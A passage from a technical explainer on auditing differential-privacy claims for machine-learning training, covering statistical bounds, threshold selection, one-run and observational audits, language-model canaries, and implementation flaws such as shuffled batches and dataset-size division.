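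They also tried a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution over the two error rates and updates it with the counts. Combined with the trade-off curve, it gave 0.95 and 7.09, close enough to the claims to call the audit nearly tight. But its result is a credible interval, which describes what to believe given the prior and isn't guaranteed to be wrong at most 5% of the time when auditors repeat the procedure. Nasr and colleagues also say it is unclear how the method's numerical approximation translates into a sound lower bound. An auditor accusing a developer of breaking a guarantee is therefore safer using 5.80 than 7.09, though 5.80 has other problems, discussed below.

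### What the assumption costs if it is wrong

A hypothetical mechanism outputs only "yes" or "no", and it outputs "yes" 40% of the time with the canary and 2% of the time without it. Its true epsilon is ln 20, about 3.0, and a typical audit would produce the counts in the example. The direct bound of 2.5 is correct, but an auditor who reported the Gaussian figure of 7.3 would accuse an honest developer of more than twice the real leakage. The Gaussian figure is too high because it extrapolates to rarer outputs that an attacker could exploit, and this mechanism has none.

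The assumption can also make the result too low. Modi and colleagues construct a mechanism whose dataset is a single number, either 0 or 1. It includes that number with probability one half, as in random batch sampling, and adds standard normal noise. If the number is 1, the output has a mean of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Any output is therefore at least half as likely when the number is 1 as when it is 0. On a Gaussian curve, that ratio would fall towards zero as the output decreased, so no value of μ fits. An attack with its threshold at 0.5 would have a false positive rate of 31% and a false negative rate of 50%, which suggests a μ of 0.5. At the same delta, that μ gives an epsilon of about 2.0, but the true epsilon is at least 3.5.

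The same mixture of distributions can arise when a mechanism takes two noisy steps and releases only the second result. Some auditors appeal to a central limit theorem, which shows that many small private steps together behave like a Gaussian mechanism. Modi and colleagues point out that the proof assumes that the attacker sees the intermediate outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who has only the final model.

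This affects the strongest results for that weaker attacker. Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured an epsilon of 7.21 on MNIST from 100 runs with the canary and 100 without. With the direct method, even a perfect attack over that many runs could support a bound of at most 3.3, so more than half of their figure depends on the Gaussian curve. They avoided the problem with sampling by training on the full dataset at every step. But their attacker saw only the final model, so the result doesn't establish an epsilon of 7.21 at 95% confidence.

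In one test with planted gradients on MNIST, Modi and colleagues got 24.4 with the Gaussian assumption and 3.5 without it, from the same models. The lower figure is the highest that 100 runs of each kind can support at their confidence level, so the attack must have made no mistakes. With no mistakes, the counts contain almost no information about how far apart the two sets of scores were, and 24.4 depends heavily on the assumed Gaussian shape.

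An auditor can use the Gaussian method to refute a developer's claim even if the real curve isn't Gaussian. If the developer's proof guarantees a particular μ and the measured limits imply a higher one, the system doesn't meet that guarantee, though this doesn't show that epsilon is 7.3. For training with random sampling, Nasr and colleagues replace the Gaussian curve with one calculated numerically from the sampling rate and the noise, and an auditor can test a claim against that curve in the same way.

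### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

All of these calculations assume that the auditor chose the threshold before looking at the test runs. Many auditors instead try every threshold and report the highest bound. Chance makes the attack look slightly better at some thresholds than at others, and the highest bound probably comes from a threshold where chance helped. A 95% limit accounts for chance at only one threshold, so the highest of hundreds of limits can be wrong more than 5% of the time.

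Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect by simulating 10,000 audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ. The bound should exceed the true μ in at most 5% of audits. With μ at 2 and the best threshold chosen on the test data, the bound was too high in 1.8% of audits with 100 runs of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. More data makes this error worse because the ordinary confidence limits leave less margin to offset it.

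Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a bound calculated this way is "technically not valid", but said the practice had become common. They also argued that the choice of threshold hardly matters under the Gaussian method, because every threshold gives the same result once there are enough observations. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true of the underlying distributions but not of a finite sample, where taking the maximum over thresholds still picks out noise.

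The simplest valid way to choose a threshold is to pick it using one set of runs and calculate the bound from another. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of privacy for whole users rather than single records, fixes its threshold on a calibration set. An auditor can also fix a list of thresholds beforehand and divide the permitted error among them (a Bonferroni correction). With 50 thresholds, each limit must then hold with 99.95% confidence instead of 97.5%. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) combines these methods by taking its list of thresholds from separate calibration runs and then correcting for the length of the list.

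A third method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the estimation error at all thresholds at once. It adds the same margin, √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)), to both error rates, where γ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of runs of each kind. With 1,000 runs and a γ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This makes little difference to a miss rate of 60%, but it raises a false positive rate of 2% to 6.3%.

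The table applies these methods to the worked example, assuming the chosen threshold still gives a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

| Calculation | Runs of each kind used for the bound | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, with no confidence level | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Threshold chosen on half of the runs | 500 | 2.3 |
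| Best of 50 thresholds listed beforehand, with Bonferroni correction | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Any threshold, with the DKW inequality | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Threshold fixed beforehand, Gaussian curve assumed | 1,000 | 7.3 |

Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a fourth method, K-fold selection, as a default. The auditor splits the runs into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and uses the other four to calculate a bound at a fifth of the permitted error. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest of the five bounds. Dorseuil and colleagues also advise choosing the method before seeing the scores, because taking the best of several valid bounds is another selection.

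They then repeated published audits and applied both the original and the valid calculations to the same scores. When they reran Nasr and colleagues' audit on a different network, the average bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04 at a claimed epsilon of 1. At a claimed epsilon of 8, it fell from 6.83 to 5.38 with the most favourable valid method, or to 4.89 with K-fold selection. In their rerun of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit of a network in which only the last layer was privately trained, the bound fell from 0.63 to 0.16 at a claimed epsilon of 1, and from 9.14 to 8.06 at a claimed epsilon of 10.

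Each drop occurs partly because the valid methods are conservative. Their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits when 5% was allowed, so tighter valid methods should be possible. The correction can also help auditors who already use separate runs to choose their threshold, as Jagielski and colleagues did. K-fold selection raised their bounds by up to 40%.

In their appendix, Modi and colleagues show how much the two shortcuts matter together. They trained 500 models on MNIST with a blank image as the canary and 500 without it. Choosing the threshold on the same models and assuming a Gaussian curve gave a bound of 4.01. Choosing the threshold on half of the models reduced it to 2.31. With the direct formula instead of the Gaussian assumption, the bounds were 1.44 and 0.89 respectively. The highest bound is four and a half times the lowest, with no change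 to the models or the attack, so it is hard to compare two published audits without knowing how each bound was calculated.

### Repeated audits and dependent runs

Repeating the whole audit and reporting the highest bound also makes a false alarm more likely. Annamalai and De Cristofaro ran five audits at each setting. For the network with a privately trained last layer, their average bounds at claimed epsilons of 1, 2 and 4 were 0.67, 1.62 and 3.64. The highest bounds were 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28, all above the claims. They reasonably attribute this to ordinary variation between audits. Even if each audit is valid at 95% confidence, five independent audits can have up to a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To report the highest of five bounds at 95% confidence, an auditor should run each audit at 99%.

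Averaging avoids this inflation but usually wastes data. If five audits each produced the counts in the worked example, the average bound would be 2.5. Pooling them into 5,000 runs of each kind would give 2.8, provided that all five used the same canary and a threshold fixed beforehand. The canary, score and training settings should also be fixed beforehand. Modi and colleagues, for example, tuned their training settings on separate models, which they discarded before the audit.

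Clopper–Pearson limits also require independent runs with the same chance of success. Suppose a mistake in handling random seeds made the 1,000 runs of each kind just 100 different runs, each repeated ten times. The rates would still be 40% and 2%, but the evidence would be only 40 detections and 2 false alarms in 100 runs of each kind, which would support a bound of 1.5, not 2.5. An auditor can catch this mistake by checking that no two runs produce identical parameters.

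Training steps counted as separate trials may not be independent or share one success rate. Each step has fresh noise, so the trials are nearly independent when the canary is a fixed gradient that hardly overlaps with those of other examples. But a planted image's gradient changes as the network learns. Nasr and colleagues found that with planted images the first 250 steps gave a higher bound than all 2,500, so the steps did not share one success rate. An auditor can still use only the early steps, but should decide how many before seeing the scores. Planting many canaries in a single model makes their scores more dependent on each other, because they all come from the same parameters, so auditors need a different calculation.

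Rounding can also distort a bound, especially under the Gaussian method, where a small change in μ changes epsilon a lot. Rounding the example's μ from 1.54 to 1.5 lowers epsilon from about 7.3 to 7.05. The auditor should keep full precision until the last step and then round the lower bound down, because rounding it up would make it higher than the data support.

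## Auditing a model that can be trained only once

An auditor can train a small image classifier hundreds of times, but not a large language model. VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, is a billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. According to Google's report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 53 trillion tokens over the whole run. The claimed epsilon is 2. With the direct formula, even a perfect attack would need 30 runs with a canary and 30 without it to refute that claim, and a realistic attack could need hundreds.

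### Many coin flips in one run

The 2023 method of Steinke and colleagues replaces many runs with many canaries:

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once, on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, included or not, so that a higher score suggests it was included.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
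5. Count the guesses and how many of them are right.

Clopper–Pearson limits don't apply here, because guesses from one model may depend on each other. But Steinke and colleagues prove that, if delta is zero, the randomized-response limit of e^ε/(e^ε + 1) on the chance of a right guess holds even given the outcomes of the other guesses. So for r guesses and any number v,

Pr[at least v are right] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v].

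The measured lower bound is the largest epsilon for which the right-hand side is at most 5%.

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 canaries, guesses on the 50 with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gets 90 of the 100 right. The point estimate of epsilon is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. A success rate of 83.6% would produce 90 or more right guesses 5% of the time, so the lower bound is ln(0.836/0.164), about 1.6. This bound refutes a claimed epsilon of 1 but not one of 2.

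Abstaining greatly affects the bound. If the auditor also guessed on the other 900 canaries and got 55% of those right, the total would be 585 out of 1,000 and the bound would fall to about 0.2. But guessing on too few canaries also limits the bound. A perfect score on 100 guesses supports a bound of only 3.5, and refuting a claimed epsilon of 8 takes about 8,900 guesses, all correct.

A δ above zero adds at most 2mδ to the right-hand side. The extra term covers mechanisms that, with probability δ, publish everything and make every guess correct. With 1,000 canaries and a δ of 0.00001, it is at most two percentage points and usually far less.

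Steinke and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 gradient canaries, each confined to its own coordinate, and an attacker who saw every training step. At claimed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at an epsilon of 8. When the attacker saw only the final model, planting more canaries didn't always help. Using too few weakened the statistics, but the network apparently lacked the capacity to memorise them all when there were too many.

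### What one run cannot reveal

Part of the shortfall would remain even with a perfect attack. The attacker in the definition of differential privacy knows every record but one, whereas the one-run attacker doesn't know the other coin flips. Suppose each of 1,000 canaries adds 1 to a count if it is included, and the mechanism publishes the count without noise. Anyone who knows 999 of the flips can work out the last one by subtraction, so no finite epsilon holds. But if the count is 520, the one-run attacker can do no better than guess "included" every time and be right 52% of the time. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) calls this effect interference.

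They also calculate the most that a one-run attacker can achieve. For canary i and output o, let

loss_i(o) = ln( Pr[o | canary i included] / Pr[o | canary i excluded] ),

where the other coin flips stay random. The best guess about that canary is right with probability e^|loss| / (1 + e^|loss|). An attacker who must make k guesses should choose the k canaries with the largest losses, and the average of this probability over those canaries and over possible runs is the highest success rate available. As the auditor adds canaries, the bound approaches the true epsilon only if the number of canaries with a loss close to that epsilon grows without limit. Randomized response applied to each record separately meets this condition, but the single count doesn't.

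Besides the problem of interference, an audit of a single run can miss leaks that affect few records or occur in few runs. A mechanism that publishes one random record is plainly not private, but it exposes only one canary, and the auditor needs many good guesses. A mechanism that publishes the whole dataset in 1% of runs gives the auditor an expected success rate of only 50.5%, because the single audited run will probably be harmless.

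DP-SGD sums gradients, so canaries interfere with each other unless each has its own coordinate, which limits the number of canaries. Keinan and colleagues found that some sharing of coordinates is worthwhile. With 1,000 coordinates and a claimed epsilon of 2, the average bound rose from 0.45 with one canary per coordinate to 0.60 with four. They also propose telling the attacker the true coin flip after each guess, to make later guesses easier.

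The conversion from guesses to epsilon loses information too, because it treats every mechanism as randomized response. Gaussian noise with a μ of 1 has an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001. Randomized response with that epsilon would let an attacker guess right 98.8% of the time, but the best possible attacker against the Gaussian noise is right only 69% of the time. The conversion turns 69% into an epsilon of 0.8. Keeping only the most confident fifth of the guesses raises the success rate to 87% and the resulting epsilon to 1.9, less than half the true value.

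### Getting more from the same run

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2024) reduces this loss by testing a whole trade-off curve. The auditor assumes that the mechanism satisfies, for example, Gaussian differential privacy with a certain μ, and calculates how many correct guesses that curve allows. If the attack made more, the auditor rejects the curve and tries a weaker guarantee. The auditor then converts the strongest leakage established this way into an epsilon. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10 at a claimed epsilon of 8. Testing the whole curve gave 4.70, and the 2023 conversion gave 3.33.

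*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a trade-off curve, but it accounts for how the auditor selects guesses. Even for a private mechanism, the most confident half of 1,000 guesses should be more accurate than average, and the paper's method calculates by how much. The method also avoids the delta term that made the 2023 conversion useless in the paper's test with a delta of 0.01 and more than 100 canaries. For DP-SGD at a claimed epsilon of 8, the new method's average bound was 4.56, while the 2023 conversion gave 1.10 from the same 500 guesses.

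Their method assumes that a guess is never more likely to be right than the best possible guess about a single canary, even for someone who knows which other guesses were right. They acknowledge that a mechanism that occasionally publishes everything would violate this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the proof has a gap. It replaces each selected guess with an ideal guess about one canary, which is valid only if the ideal guess is at least as accurate. In the Gaussian example above, an ideal guess is right 69% of the time on average, but the selected guesses are right 87% of the time. The replacement works only when the auditor guesses about every canary.

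One of their results also looks suspicious. At a claimed epsilon of 2, with 1,000 canaries and 500 guesses, the bound averaged 2.19 over five repetitions. Valid 95% bounds would very rarely average more than the claim unless the training code had a fault. An auditor should therefore not accuse a developer based on this method alone.

Other work tries to improve the attacker's guesses, which matters most when the attacker sees only the final model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) trains a separate model to predict what score each example would get if it were left out of training. An easy example then needs a higher score than a difficult one before the attacker guesses "included". *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries using gradients computed through the training process.

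Agrawal and colleagues use the scores directly instead of guesses. They give each gradient canary its own coordinate, add up the noisy gradients there over T steps, and divide by √T to get its score. The score is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² if the canary was left out, and approximately normal with mean √T·q·C and variance σ² + q(1 − q)C² if it was included, where q is the sampling rate and C the clipping length. In their run of 2,500 steps, the two means were about 1.56 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates both means and variances from the canaries, allows for estimation error, and reports the lowest epsilon consistent with the estimates.

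At a claimed epsilon of 8, this gave 6.65. Agrawal and colleagues also put three faults into the training code, left the claimed epsilon at 8, and audited each version with all three methods.

| Training code | True epsilon | 2023 conversion | Trade-off curve | Gaussian scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
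| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The 2023 conversion detected none of the faults, the trade-off curve detected two, and Gaussian scoring detected all three.

Gaussian scoring assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing in a canary's coordinate, and that the scores are close to normal far out in the tails, where there are few observations to check. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the normal approximation is off by about 2 parts in 100 million. That is far less than their delta of 0.00001, but the definition of differential privacy multiplies one of the two probabilities by e^ε, about 3,000 here, which could raise the error above delta. An error of that size would matter if the measured ε were 8.2 against a claim of 8, but it hardly matters when the measured ε is 16.

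### Auditing language models

A canary for a language model has to be unusual enough to stand out, but not so strange that the model can't learn it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted one canary in the training text of a small model and found that none of the seven versions trained with DP-SGD, at various epsilons, memorised it. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, while fine-tuning it privately on chat dialogues. Its canaries used tokens that never occurred in those dialogues.

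*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda et al., 2025) built canaries from pairs of tokens that never occur next to each other in the training data. For a model fine-tuned at a claimed epsilon of 4, it measured a lower bound of about 1. The attacker could neither insert gradients nor see intermediate models, so this audit is much closer to what an outsider could do than the CIFAR-10 audits above. Its lower bound is also much further from the claimed epsilon than theirs.

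In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the canaries. They ask Gemma 3 for text resembling the private data and raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The resulting canaries are odd but partly coherent, and the auditor can read and repeat them freely because they contain no private data. The attack's score is the log probability of the canary after fine-tuning minus its log probability before.

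In tests on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, these canaries were easier to detect than token pairs, random tokens or real emails. Most of these tests used no privacy protection. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller model privately, their canaries still leaked in cases where every other type gave an estimated μ below 1.35. At that level, an attack detects 75% of canaries with a 25% false alarm rate. These estimates come from the most favourable threshold, so they are useful for ranking canaries but can't refute a claimed epsilon. For the main results, Mitchell and colleagues planted each canary ten times, which in a private model would test the much weaker guarantee for ten records changing together.

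Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic data, the artificial emails that a fine-tuned model generates for release in place of real ones. They train a second model on 100,000 of these emails and test it for traces of the original canaries. They report that the emails still leak a good deal, though less than the fine-tuned model itself. However, their pseudocode adds the included canaries to the second model's training data, a step their prose description does not mention. An auditor who followed the pseudocode would detect the canaries even if the synthetic emails revealed nothing.

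VaultGemma has a stronger formal claim than any of these fine-tuned models because its guarantee covers all of its training. The claimed epsilon of 2, at a delta of about one in 9 billion, applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate units. If a document fills one sequence and appears seven times, the document's guarantee may be as weak as an epsilon of 14.

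Google tested the finished model for memorisation. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared the model's continuation with the sample's next 50 tokens. It counted exact matches and near matches, which differed by up to 10%. Google detected no matches of either kind, although every earlier Gemma model it tested had memorised some text. Those earlier models were all trained without differential privacy.

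The report gives no measured lower bound on epsilon, and this test can't provide one. Finding no copies in a million samples suggests that fewer than about three samples in a million would be copied under the same conditions. But reproducing 50 tokens is much harder than detecting whether a sequence was in the data, so a model could be far from private and still pass. It is too late to run a one-run audit on the released model, but doing so would have added little to training, since 10,000 planted sequences are a minute share of 13 trillion tokens of data. To refute the claim, an attack would have needed about 900 correct guesses out of 1,000.

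### Auditing without planting anything

Observational auditing does not change the training data. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to guarantees that protect only a record's label, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement, and treat the rest of the record as public. After training, the auditor flips a coin for each record to decide whether the attacker sees the real label or a substitute drawn from the predictions of a proxy model, which may be an earlier version of the same system. The attacker then uses the audited model to guess whether the label is real. Every training record can serve as a canary, and the auditor uses the trade-off curve method to convert the correct guesses into a bound.

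This also requires the substitutes to look like real labels, an assumption that coin-flip canaries don't need. If the proxy labels some photographs of cats as trucks, the attacker can spot the substitutes without any leakage from the audited model, and the audit will overstate epsilon. Kalemaj and colleagues define τ as the largest difference in probability between real and substitute labels, and prove a corrected bound that falls as τ rises. Because τ is hard to estimate, they recommend setting it to zero if the proxy is the best model available.

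That recommendation seems too generous. The attacker also has the audited model, and if that model classifies better than the proxy, the attacker can use it to spot poor substitutes even for records the model never saw in training. An auditor could check for this by running the same game on records that the developer held out.

Kalemaj and colleagues audited four training methods on CIFAR-10. They measured an epsilon between 0.43 and 0.90 at a claimed epsilon of 1, between 1.86 and 2.22 at a claimed epsilon of 10, and between 2.13 and 2.53 with no privacy protection. The results were similar to those of a standard membership inference audit. But the last two ranges overlap, so an auditor who measured 2.2 could not tell whether the model had weak protection or none.

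Whole records are harder to substitute than labels. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) instead compares records known to be in the training data with records known to be absent. The two groups may, however, differ for other reasons. If the known members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can separate them by vocabulary, and a careless audit would report leakage even for a model whose outputs did not depend on its training data.

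To correct for this, the auditor estimates each record's propensity π, the probability that it is a member judging by the record alone, and randomly discards guesses that were easy for that reason. In one version, the auditor keeps a guess with probability

exp(−|ln(π/(1 − π))|),

which is 1 for a propensity of 0.5, 1/4 for 0.8 and about 1/100 for 0.99. The bound is valid only if the estimated propensities don't understate how much the records give away. Another researcher can refute them by building a better classifier, but no test can confirm them. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the audit is impossible.

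### Choosing a method

The choice of audit depends largely on whether the developer cooperates before training. In the table, a null result means that the measured bound is below the claimed epsilon or, in the last row, that the test finds no copied text.

| Runs affordable | Access available | Method | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds or more | Training code and data | One canary, present in half of the runs | This attack found no violation; the result is uninformative if the number of runs caps the bound below the claim |
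| One | Can insert gradients and see every step | Canaries in separate coordinates, with Gaussian scoring | A large error in the noise or sampling is unlikely; small errors and clipping bugs remain possible |
| One | Can plant examples, but sees only the final model | Coin-flip canaries, with the 2023 conversion or a trade-off curve | Very little, because such bounds can fall far below the true epsilon |
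| None | Finished model, training records and a good proxy for labels | Observational label audit | The attack found no strong memorisation of labels; weak protection and none can look alike |
| None | Finished model, with known members and similar non-members | Zero-run audit with propensity correction | Perhaps only that the correction discarded most of the guesses |
| None | Finished model and samples of its training text | Prompting with the start of each sample | Word-for-word copying is rare for such samples; epsilon remains unmeasured |

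## Measured leakage above the claimed value

Auditors have refuted the privacy claims of published training code several times. In each case below, the theorem was sound for the algorithm it described, but the code implemented a slightly different one. The difference was sometimes a shortcut common in the field and sometimes a single wrong variable name.

### Shuffled batches

Developers who shuffle their data at the start of each epoch (one pass through the dataset) often report the epsilon for independent sampling, because nobody has proved a tight upper bound for shuffled training. They shuffle for speed, since independent sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and its batches vary in size.

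Independent sampling may leave a record out of an epoch or include it several times, and the varying batch sizes help to hide it, whereas shuffling puts it in exactly one batch of known size per epoch. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, constructed a pair of datasets that exploits this. Their simplified mechanism adds noise to the sum of each batch and publishes the result. Every ordinary record is −1, and the target record is +1 in one dataset and a blank that counts as 0 in the other. With B records per batch, the total before noise is −B in every batch except the target's, where it is −B + 2 if the target is present and −B + 1 if it is blank.

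A third neighbouring rule, called zero-out, replaces a record with a blank. The dataset keeps its size, but the sum changes by no more than if the record had been removed. Chua and colleagues used a pair of datasets that differ in this way to calculate lower bounds on epsilon for shuffling, and in some settings these are above the upper bounds for independent sampling. They only conjecture that the pair is the worst case, and their mechanism computes no gradients.

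At the NDSS security conference in 2026, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, presented an audit that tests this theory. Their attacker doesn't know which of the T batches holds the target, so the score takes every possibility into account. If y_t is the published total of batch t plus B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the score for one epoch is

Σ_t exp((2y_t − 2)/σ²) / Σ_t exp((y_t − ½)/σ²).

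The attacker scores each epoch by dividing the probability of the observed totals if the target is present by their probability if it is blank, then multiplies the scores of all the epochs. No other score can separate the two cases better. With 100 batches, one epoch and a σ of 1, independent sampling would give an epsilon of 0.73, but the audit measured 4.01. With enough simulated runs, up to a billion, the results matched but did not exceed the lower bounds of Chua and colleagues.

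Annamalai and colleagues then ran the simplified mechanism with 101 combinations of noise, batches and epochs from two papers: De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) on image classifiers, and Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) on language models. De and colleagues say they shuffled the data but reported the epsilon for independent sampling. Li and colleagues don't mention shuffling, but their code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. About two-thirds of the settings showed a substantial gap between the measured leakage and the claimed epsilon. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

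| Dataset | Noise σ | Epochs | Claimed epsilon | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These figures show that the published settings don't guarantee the published epsilon when the data are shuffled. That is enough to refute the claim, even though the figures don't come from attacks on the released models, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every pair of datasets. The auditors chose the best threshold on the same runs that they used for the bound, which could explain the small excess on CIFAR-10 but not a jump from 3 to 12.73.

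Audits of real networks also measured leakage above the claimed value, but only with a strong attacker. Annamalai and colleagues trained a small classifier on clothing images for one epoch with batches of 100. The attacker could insert a gradient for the target and an opposite gradient for the last record of every other batch, which recreates the baseline. At claimed epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, the audit measured 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78. An attacker who could insert only the target's gradient got bounds below the claims. In a 2024 version of Annamalai and colleagues' paper, the stronger attacker measured only 0.96 at a claimed epsilon of 1 with batches of 1,000. The researchers suspect that the other records' gradients disturb the score in large batches, so this result doesn't show that large batches are safe.

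Leakage is higher than with a full shuffle when programs shuffle only within a small buffer, or form the batches first and then shuffle the batches, as some do. In settings where independent sampling gives an epsilon of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 for a full shuffle, 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 for shuffling whole batches. A search of public code on GitHub found about 290 files that batch before shuffling, compared with 10,800 that shuffle first. The files that batch first were for ordinary training, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

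Annamalai and colleagues recommend avoiding shuffling until someone proves tighter guarantees for it. They also suggest balls-in-bins sampling, which has tight proofs and independently assigns each record to one random batch per epoch. For a model that is already trained, the developer can instead correct the accounting. Each record affects only one step per epoch, so training for E epochs satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = √E/σ under the zero-out rule, even if the attacker knows the order of the data. For the MNLI setting, μ is about 9.7, which gives an epsilon of about 87 at a delta of 0.00001, a valid bound that guarantees almost no privacy.

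### Dividing by the size of the dataset

The proofs that Wang and colleagues examined omit the division of the noisy sum by the expected batch size, qN. Under the add-or-remove rule, the effect of this division is easiest to derive for full-batch training, where q is 1. One dataset has N records and its neighbour has N + 1. The noise in each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation σC, which becomes σC/N for the smaller dataset and σC/(N + 1) for the larger after the division. The second is N/(N + 1) times the first. With 1,000 records, the difference is 0.1%, which is too small to detect in a single coordinate.

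But a network has n parameters, and each provides another sample of the noise. The attacker knows both datasets and can calculate the gradients. Apart from one direction, in which the averages also differ, the two cases then differ only in the spread of the noise. The attacker multiplies each coordinate's noise by N/(σC), squares it and adds up the results. For the smaller dataset, this total has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). For the larger dataset the mean is n · (N/(N + 1))², or roughly n − 2n/N. The means are 2n/N apart, so the number of standard deviations between them is

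(2n/N) / √(2n) = √(2n)/N.

The noise level σ cancels out, so adding more noise doesn't help. The separation also grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Wang and colleagues audited single steps of four published methods: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. They compared datasets of four and five records, using σ = 10 and running 10,000 trials per result. All four methods leaked more than the standard proof allows, although the paper shows the amounts only in plots. The smaller networks have 26,010 parameters. With so few records, the exact ratio matters. It puts the two totals about 41 standard deviations apart, so a violation is unsurprising.

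The audit used DPSUR's own code but Opacus 0.15.0 reimplementations of the other three algorithms, because their released programs used Opacus versions that divide differently from the papers' descriptions. Those three results therefore refute the privacy claims for the algorithms as the papers describe them. DPSUR divides by the number of records drawn, which the extra record changes only when it is in the batch. DPSUR's measured leakage exceeded its claimed value by a smaller amount.

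Tests on five records are weak evidence about normal training, and Wang and colleagues found that their audit needed too much computation for large datasets. The formula can give a rough estimate for those. For a network with 1,485,217 parameters and a dataset of 60,000 images, √(2n)/N is about 0.029 per step, which gives a μ of 0.41 over 200 steps, or an epsilon of about 1.6 at a delta of 0.00001. With a σ of 10 and a sampling rate of 0.005, the record's own gradient contributes a μ of only about 0.007 over those steps, by the usual approximation for many small steps. Nearly all of the leakage would therefore come from the division. It would reveal only whether the dataset has one record more or fewer, but an attacker who knows the rest of the data could use that to tell whether the record is present.

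The Opacus library's default averaging has divided the sum in three ways, depending on the version. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, and 0.14 and 0.15 divide by qN. According to the paper's version table, versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by qN rounded down to a whole number, but the paper's introduction dates this change to 1.5. Version 1.5.4 can also leave the sum undivided, which matches the proof.

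Rounding down makes the problem rarer but more severe. At a sampling rate of 0.005, most pairs of neighbouring datasets have the same divisor, so the division is harmless post-processing. But going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises the divisor from 700 to 701. The separation becomes √(2n)/700, or about 2.5 standard deviations per step for the larger network, and the guarantee has to hold for that pair too. Wang and colleagues recount an earlier audit of Opacus that measured an epsilon of about 2.5 on small datasets, where the library's own calculation gave 1.2. The audit found no such gap on large datasets, but a test can easily miss the one pair in 200 for which the divisor changes.

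The size of a dataset is rarely secret, and declaring it public removes the averaging problem because both datasets then have the same divisor, but it also changes the claim. Under the add-or-remove rule, neighbouring datasets have different sizes, so publishing the exact size breaks the definition. Under the replacement rule the size can be public, but swapping one record for another can move the sum by 2C instead of C, so the developer must double the noise or accept a larger epsilon. The zero-out rule requires neither, because the blank still counts towards the size and the sum moves by at most C. Declaring the size public therefore works if the developer restates the guarantee under the zero-out rule, but it does not defend the original claim.

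Developers who want to keep the add-or-remove rule can divide by a constant chosen without looking at the data. They must fix the sampling rate and the number of steps in the same way, because software often calculates these from the number of records too.

### Bugs in private training code

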